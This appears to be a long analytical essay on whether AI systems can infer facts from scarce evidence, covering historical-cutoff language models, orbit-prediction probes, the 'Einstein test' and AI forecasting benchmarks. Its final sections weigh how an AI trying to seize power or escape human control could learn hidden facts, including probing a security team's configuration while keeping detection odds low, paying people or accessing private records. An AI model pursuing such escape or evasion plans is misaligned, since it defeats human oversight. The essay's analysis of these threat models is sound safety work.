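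Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, ran a cleaner test with a much weaker model. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on text from before 1931, when nobody had written a program for a digital computer. They showed models trained on such text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved some of the problems and improved slowly with size, but every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. So a model can learn something from a few examples in a field absent from its training data. Models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes code, did far better.

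### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

Nature is harder to learn than a game because several laws can fit the same observations, and there is no win to confirm that a learner has found the right one. In the 17th century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would also get from the orbits to the force law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on planetary motion, and it learned to predict the planets' paths very accurately.

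To find out what it had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. The idea is that a network given a small amount of information about a new task has to fill in the rest from its own assumptions, and the way it does so reveals what they are. In this case the new task was to predict the force on a planet. A network that had absorbed Newton's mechanics should have produced forces that follow

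F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When Vafa and colleagues ran an automatic search for the formula that best described the network's forces, the result was a nonsensical law.

Accurate prediction without the right law is possible because there is more than one way to predict an orbit. A network that can look back over a long stretch of the path can fit an ellipse to it and extend the curve, as Kepler might have done. A network that sees only the last two positions would have to use something like

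next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration depends on the force, so this network would benefit from learning how the force varies with distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the original network failed even after training on as many as 20 billion tokens. It looks for the answer in inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network's design before training.

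These results count against the idea that enough observation leads to understanding by itself. The network had vastly more data than Newton, who had good data on only a few planets and moons. Unlike the three frames of the apple, the orbits also contained the information the network needed, because elliptical motion with the Sun at one focus implies an inverse-square force. The shortcoming was in how the network learned, which gives some support to the claim that a better reasoner could learn more from the same observations. The missing law also matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their probes also did better when retrained for new tasks that relied on the same mechanics.

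*Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay from Asimov Press, makes the much broader claim that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but would never have found radio. In the 19th century, Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few short equations. They implied the existence of waves that nobody had detected, which eventually led to radio. The orbit experiment is consistent with the essay's claim but can't establish that such a system would never find radio. Its network was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned only about orbits, and had no test-time reasoning to work out what its predictions implied. Researchers can't simply repeat the experiment with a current reasoning model, because its training data includes Newton's work.

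### How few observations Einstein needed

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that discovery requires abduction, which is inventing an explanation for something surprising, and that language models lack this ability. The paper's example is general relativity, a theory that went beyond the data available at the time. Zahavy thinks machines are already good at induction, which finds a general rule in many cases, and are rapidly mastering deduction, which works out the consequences of premises.

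He argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted almost everything. The only known anomaly was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started instead from his realisation in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, so that someone falling freely wouldn't feel their own weight. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found nearly the right equations, but they rejected them in the mistaken belief that they didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein announced the final version in November 1915.

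Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's assumptions, and that it might notice that the constant speed of light in electromagnetic theory clashes with Newton's absolute time. But he thinks it cannot invent the assumptions that resolve such a conflict. According to *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, an article in The Decoder, he accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms. His objection concerns causes that nobody has yet put into words, which he thinks Einstein found by imagining physical sensations.

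The history supports Zahavy's claim about scarce data better than his claim about machines. His point about prediction errors applies to training, but a trained model can reason about a contradiction between two theories even if both fit the data, as he accepts. He offers no experiment showing that imagined sensations are necessary, and a model can also use words to follow a thought experiment about a falling man.

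The case also offers limited support for the view that a strong reasoner needs few observations. Einstein used few, but they were unusually informative. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion. A number that precise takes only about 30 bits to write down, far less than a webcam frame contains, but a webcam couldn't have measured it. Other experiments had detected no change in the speed of light as the Earth moved. Einstein inherited these results from people who had spent decades deciding what to measure and building the instruments. His theory explained Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted a successful prediction, which they didn't get until the eclipse of 1919.

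A recent attempt at quantum gravity is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal that he had worked on extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. OpenAI supplied the computing power, and its head, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the proposal. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had caused, and the critic Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. If the mathematics holds up, the proposal will join several existing theories of quantum gravity. Science 2.0 notes that no experiment has yet confirmed any of them, and further derivation can't decide between them while they all remain consistent and agree with the existing data.

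### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is often called the Einstein test. The writer Adam Mastroianni is sceptical of the general idea. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes his joke that an AI trained on everything known in ancient Greece would say that nobody can land on the moon, because the moon is a god. But Anaxagoras had already argued that the moon was made of earth, and a reasoner could have found that idea in the texts and weighed it against the others. To build a rocket, it would also have needed chemistry that nobody had yet observed.

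To test the jump itself, the collection of texts would have to end before 1907, when Einstein published his idea about acceleration and gravity. A collection that ended in 1911 could contain that idea, and a model that then found the equations would have done mainly what Zahavy already thinks machines can do.

Several groups have trained models on historical text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English and compared it with other models on standard multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

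| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The comparison disadvantages the older models because some questions assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a twin trained on modern web text and found that removing such questions roughly halved the gap between them. But the models with cutoffs before 1915 scored close to chance on the hard questions, so if one of them failed to discover relativity, that would show very little about what a strong reasoner could do with the same texts.

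The texts are also poor in quality and coverage. Software has to transcribe them from scanned pages, and Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although its books also include science. Both projects used mainly English sources, whereas Einstein published in German and relied on mathematics published largely in German and French. A model could hardly reproduce his reasoning without the papers he had read.

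Leakage is the opposite problem, because a model could appear to discover an answer that was already in its training data. A misdated book or a modern editor's footnote can introduce later facts, and more capable transcription software sometimes inserts modern ones. Although talkie's training texts were supposed to end in 1930, the model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

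Training a model to hold a conversation can introduce further knowledge from after its cutoff date. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to generate practice conversations, and they acknowledge that this made some of talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, building each practice answer from a source written before 1913 and using only words from that source or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

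Luo and colleagues checked whether historical models lack knowledge from after their cutoffs by measuring how poorly they predict descriptions of events. The score is the model's loss on the text in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, so a 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ scores 0.9 bits per byte. Historical models' scores rose for events after their cutoffs, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise. This is good evidence that the cutoffs broadly worked. But the scores are averaged over thousands of events, so one leaked footnote about curved spacetime would hardly change them, even though it could ruin an Einstein test.

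GPT-1900's developer has gone further towards a real test. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a version trained first on pre-1900 text, then on physics texts from the same period, and later with instruction training and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. The developer built it from a separate base because the standard one includes some data from after 1900. Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because if the person designing the rewards knows about relativity and favours answers that resemble it, the model can learn the theory that way even if no text mentions it.

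A cheaper approach is to give a modern model a historical problem in disguise. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles that omit the field's technical terms. However, a model may still recognise the problem. A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates this. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and publicly available weights had to say which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did with equations that Lorentz had explained by an invisible aether. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones, with 12 attempts at each. With the original names, the model was right 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name with an arbitrary label, accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

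The model got 83% of the invented cases right with the names and 25% without them. No history book contains these cases, so recalling history alone can't explain the results. The names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating what the quantities meant. In the relativity case, the model was right every time even without the names, because the expression 1 ÷ √(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. Changing the labels therefore doesn't stop a model trained on texts about relativity from recognising it.

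## Inferring strategic facts that no one has recorded

There are large public records of places and well-known writers, but a plan may depend on something nobody has written down, such as whether a rival means to attack or whether a computer system has a hidden alarm. If an AI could infer such strategic facts from very little evidence, people would find it hard to hide anything important from it. Whether it could do so depends on the fact, because some facts leave many more clues than others.

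Many strategic facts are new instances of a familiar pattern. Suppose a plan depends on how a minister will react when newspapers call for her resignation. Nobody has recorded her reaction, because it hasn't happened yet, but many other officials have faced similar pressure. If 70% of them stayed on for at least a month (an invented figure), 70% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that she will too, and her past conduct would then raise or lower it.

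Other facts follow from premises that anyone can examine. When a company publishes a program's source code, finding an undiscovered flaw in it requires only computation, as does finding a mathematical proof.

The hardest facts to infer are arbitrary and leave little trace. If a general picks the day of an attack by rolling a die and tells no one, there is almost no outside evidence of whether it will be Tuesday or Thursday. Knowledge of warfare may help a model rule out some days, but not choose among the rest.

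A single plan can depend on all three. An attacker who has found a flaw in published code also has to know whether the target has installed a corrected version, and the attacker can't learn that from the code.

### What thinking can add to the evidence

A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why more thought wouldn't help with the general's die. If a reasoner draws a conclusion Z from evidence X, and Z has no other connection with the fact Y, then

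I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In plain words, thinking can't add information about the world that the evidence lacks. The evidence here means everything the reasoner has to go on, so for an AI model it includes what training has stored as well as the prompt.

Suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely codes, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. Clues about the owner narrow the list to 128 codes, all still equally likely. The clues have supplied 3 bits, and 7 are still missing. A burglar's best guess has a 1 in 128 chance of being right, however long or cleverly he thinks. To improve his odds, he has to learn something new, for instance by trying a code.

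He may not get even that far, because a real reasoner can miss some of what the clues contain. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages. By the standard measure, an opponent's encrypted messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but they are useless to someone who can't break the cipher. The paper therefore measures information relative to a set V of predictors that a particular reasoner is able to use:

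usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X)

Each H is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in the set can achieve, first without the evidence and then with it. A hurried burglar who understands only one clue might narrow 1,024 possible codes to 512. His loss would fall from 10 bits to 9, so the clues contain one usable bit for him. With more thought, he might understand all the clues and narrow the codes to 128. He would then have 3 usable bits, and his best guess would be four times as likely to be right as when he hurried. Further thought wouldn't help him, because he would already have understood every clue.

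This doesn't violate the inequality because, according to *Data Checklist* (2024), processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Decrypting a message does this, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). The same paper says a piece of evidence can also have negative value for a limited reasoner, who would have predicted better by ignoring it.

So a lot depends on how much of the available evidence people leave unused, and with encrypted messages that may be nearly all of it. Many ciphers use a short key, and a long message then usually has only one sensible decryption. The secret is safe only because finding the key would take too much computation, whereas no advance in computation would reveal the roll of the general's die. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that in December 2026 US agencies and eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic,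 issued joint statements about recent advances in cryptography and urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The blogger was still waiting for the situation to become clearer, so this is at most a hint that a computational barrier has weakened.

### Facts that chaos puts out of reach

Some facts about the future cannot be predicted even though the present state of the world determines them. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess from historical averages.

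Better instruments help only a little. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days (log₂(1,000) is about 10), and another 1,000-fold improvement adds ten more. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum physics rules out perfect precision, so at some point no one can collect the information needed for a longer forecast.

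Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July's average rainfall is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could find statistical patterns that people have missed, although in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and they think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence might find it hard to control someone precisely over the long term. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects a person's overall behaviour.

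This is a better argument against predicting someone's behaviour months ahead than against manipulating them, because a manipulator can watch how the person reacts and adjust, much as meteorologists correct their forecasts each day with new measurements. But the manipulator then relies on observation as well as prediction.

### Forecasting as the best measured substitute

Researchers usually can't check a model's inferences about secret decisions. Forecasting is the best-measured substitute. If a question concerns an event after the model's training cutoff, the answer can't be in its training data, and anyone can score the forecast once the outcome is known.

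AI systems have become very good at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. Many of the benchmark's questions ask about time series such as share prices or economic statistics, which are easy to forecast automatically. AI systems had matched superforecasters on those questions in May. The other questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too.

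The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It is also unclear what the systems add to the market prices supplied with the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August with those prices. Among the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

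A market price reflects what many traders have seen and thought, so a system that stays near it relies on their observations. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* therefore objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. For example, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

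Forecasting tournaments provide separate evidence. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to people who had not been aboard. One man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

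*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a harder test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too small a margin to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. But four of the ten professionals each did better than every individual AI system.

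Over a few months, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people at predicting public events. Most of these events are new instances of familiar patterns, and forecasters can score well on them without being able to learn secrets. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give each of the 128 possible codes for the burglar's safe a probability of 1/128 without knowing which one opens it.

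### Forecasts with and without fresh news

Researchers can measure how much of this skill depends on new observations by withholding them. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, collected 150 questions from two prediction markets in September 2026. Every two days while a question was open, they also saved what four search services returned for it, because later searches leak the answers. When they repeated the searches after the events and filtered the results by date, one service's results still effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions.

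The table shows Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
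| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Market price | no figure | 0.176 |

Without search results, every model scored worse than a constant answer of 50%. This may understate the value of background knowledge, because Tao and colleagues had left out questions whose market price was below 10% or above 90%, and background knowledge would probably have helped most with those.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that background knowledge can help more. They tested 12 models on 230 events, most of which had several possible outcomes. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would be right 22.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 47% of the time without tools and 56.4% with access to dated news, while the market was right 64.5% of the time. On the Brier score, the model's background knowledge alone closed about 44% of the gap between an even spread and the market,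 and adding the tools raised this to 79%.

News lowered the Brier scores of all 12 models. As the events unfolded, forecasts made with news improved, while those made without it stayed nearly the same. Forecasts also improved about ten times as much from one forecast date to the next when a lot of new evidence had appeared as when little had. The comparison favours news somewhat, because Ye and colleagues removed events with too little press coverage.

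How recent the news is matters, as well as access to it. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 answered 330 questions about events from January to March 2026 without being given options to choose from. It could search about 7 million older articles throughout. Its final accuracy was 24.8% when new articles also arrived every day, compared with 17.9% when they didn't. It reached 31.2% when it took each question separately on the day before the answer became known, with all the news up to that point.

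Older studies mostly agree. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), letting a model search for itself improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. Giving it market prices instead of search access closed about 42% of that gap, which again suggests that prices can substitute for observations. In *Hindcast* (2026), retrieving evidence helped eight of nine models.

But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that more news sometimes made forecasts worse, because models gave too much weight to rumours or the most recent events. In ForecastGym, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a team's 2018 win for pages about the coming match, which made its forecast worse.

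Tao and colleagues also looked at why the models trailed the market. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash, which knew the outcomes for this purpose, examine the cases in which the models were furthest behind. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information that the models had missed as to information they had misread. Its judgement may be unreliable, but the examples are instructive:

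- One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so only one number would do. Three of them still gave it a probability between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.
- Another question was whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. The projections that the search services found went no higher than 46,000, but the market gave it a 99% chance, and the album sold 61,000. The evidence was probably in sales and streaming data outside the searchable web.
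- In some cases nothing public pointed to the outcome, and the market was unsure too.

Better reasoning would have fixed the canal forecast, because the models already had the decisive fact, but it would not have revealed the album's sales. Somebody evidently had data on those sales, but a fact can be well known to other people and still be missing from everything an AI has read.

### More reasoning or more searching

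It is harder to tell how much reasoning contributes, because a model that thinks for longer usually also searches more. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at five effort settings and found that accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting but did not improve further at the highest. The model also used its tools much more at the second-highest setting than at lower ones, so some of the gain probably came from reading more news.

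*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, has the same difficulty. Prize-winning systems in one 2025 tournament called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. The winners usually divided these calls among research, forecasting and criticism of the draft forecast.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) offers better evidence that reasoning can replace some observation. It compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 to forecast the answers to 90 questions that resolved in May 2026. An ordinary system alternated between thinking and searching, while a structured system had to break each question into factors and search for evidence about each one. At medium and high reasoning effort, the structured system forecast more accurately with substantially fewer searches. At low effort, the ordinary system became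 much less accurate, while the structured one stayed fairly accurate. But people had designed the structure, and 90 questions is a small sample.

Longer reasoning seems to help less with facts that are already on record. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when the model wrote more than eight times as much reasoning. This is compatible with the earlier finding that some thinking helps models recall facts, since most of the benefit could come early.

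None of these forecasting comparisons varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the evidence the same. ForecastGym's saved search results would make that possible, because every run can use the same pages.

### Why missing facts could restrain an AI

On one view, these limits reduce the risks from AI. A plan to seize power or escape human control would probably depend on many facts that nobody has recorded. An AI would have to observe or experiment to learn them, which would take time and might alert people.

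Suppose an AI must identify which of 128 configurations a security team uses. If it can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining options, it needs seven tests. If each test has an independent 5% chance of alerting the team, the chance that all seven go unnoticed is about 70%. If the AI can only try the configurations one at a time, it needs about 64 tries on average, and the chance that 64 tries all go unnoticed is less than 4%. A more intelligent AI might find the better tests, but it would still need at least seven yes-or-no answers to identify the configuration reliably.

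A complicated plan can easily fail even when the forecasts behind it are accurate. If it depends on ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, it succeeds only about 35% of the time. Current models may also underestimate this risk. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave an event in ForecastGym a probability near 5%, the event happened 38% of the time. An AI that overestimates its knowledge might fail early enough for people to notice, though a failed attempt could also do a lot of damage.

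A planner also needs to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action, which is a different kind of prediction from those in most tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

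A good answer to a conditional question may still mislead a planner. Suppose officials who receive threats resign more often than others. This could be because threats work, or because people mostly threaten officials who are already in trouble. A forecaster can predict resignations well without knowing which explanation is true, but a planner who wants to send a threat needs to know, and passive observation may not show which it is.

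### Why the restraint might be weak

On the opposing view, thinking can't create information, but an AI would seldom lack the information it needs. Training data cover few subjects as densely as human behaviour and software. GPT-5.6 Sol's results without tools suggest that this knowledge is useful for new events, and an AI may be able to find software flaws without further evidence. An AI would then have to observe only what it couldn't predict or derive.

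Observation can also be quick. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives examples from Preseen, a forecasting company with which its author works. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. The author thinks an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system from the company FutureSearch that had read 16 websites within two minutes of receiving a question about the common cold. Reading public websites also rarely alerts anyone, so the argument that observation takes time and attracts attention is weak when an AI can observe this way.

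But many strategic facts aren't on public websites. The Hindustan Times expects that people will still be able to collect information in the real world, while AI combines more of it than any person could. An AI could also pay or persuade people to collect information for it, or gain access to private records. Those methods are slower and more conspicuous than web searches, so the restraint would return for the facts that people guard most carefully.

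An AI might also choose a plan that makes the missing fact unimportant. If one plan works against 120 of the 128 security configurations, it succeeds about 94% of the time without any tests. Uncertainty protects people only when no such plan is available. Few secrets are as hard to infer as the roll of a die, because most leave evidence. A general who has chosen a day to attack, for example, usually has to move fuel and cancel leave beforehand.

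### Experience from simulation and self-play

An AI may not need outside experience if it can generate its own. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, but both players in Go can see the whole board. Stratego is a better comparison for strategic facts because each player hides information from the other.

In Stratego, each player starts by arranging 40 pieces, including a flag, and the opponent can see where the pieces are but not what they are. There are about 1.4 × 10³³ possible arrangements, so identifying the opponent's would take about 110 bits of information if all were equally likely. A program can still play both sides of as many games as its computers allow, because the rules determine the result of every move. DeepMind's DeepNash learned through this kind of self-play and reached the level of expert human players in 2022.

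A program can't learn from self-play what a particular opponent has hidden. Suppose that good players put the flag in the back row 90% of the time, spread evenly over its ten squares (invented figures). A program that has learned this will guess the right square 9% of the time before the first move, compared with 2.5% for a random guess. More practice can't improve on 9% if the opponent follows the same pattern. To do better, the program has to watch which pieces move, since the flag can't, and attack pieces to reveal their ranks.

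DeepNash could play well without this knowledge because Stratego has two players with directly opposed interests. In such games, some strategy, usually one that varies its moves at random, guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. The program therefore doesn't need an accurate model of its opponent. Most political and commercial situations offer no such guarantee, because people can cooperate, form alliances or misunderstand each other. Meta's program Cicero, which plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy, learned partly from records of games between people.

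No exact rules determine what happens to the minister facing calls to resign. Someone would have to build a simulator from records of how people behave, and any mistake in it would affect every simulated crisis. Goel and colleagues limited FutureSim to prediction for a related reason. If an agent's actions could change events, the simulation would have to accurately simulate events that never happened.

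Using AI models to play the people doesn't remove this problem. In another of their experiments, three copies of the same DeepSeek model forecast the same events and could see the group's combined prediction. The scoring rewarded distinct, informative forecasts, but the copies' forecasts became more similar, and the copies did about as well as a single copy working alone. A simulated cabinet made from copies of one model might likewise agree for reasons unrelated to how ministers behave.

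Models can practice on recorded history when the task is only to predict. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on a larger model's attempts to forecast past events, then tested it on later ones. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%, and it used its research tools more than twice as often, so it had probably learned, in part, to look things up. Its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. Replaying history also can't show how an official would have answered a letter that nobody sent.

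Published software is much closer to Stratego, and in one respect easier, because an attacker can copy a program, run it privately on millions of inputs and see which ones make it fail. These experiments are fast and the target never sees them, so the need to experiment does little to protect public code. The attacker still has to find out whether the target runs the flawed version, but that may take only one request to its server.
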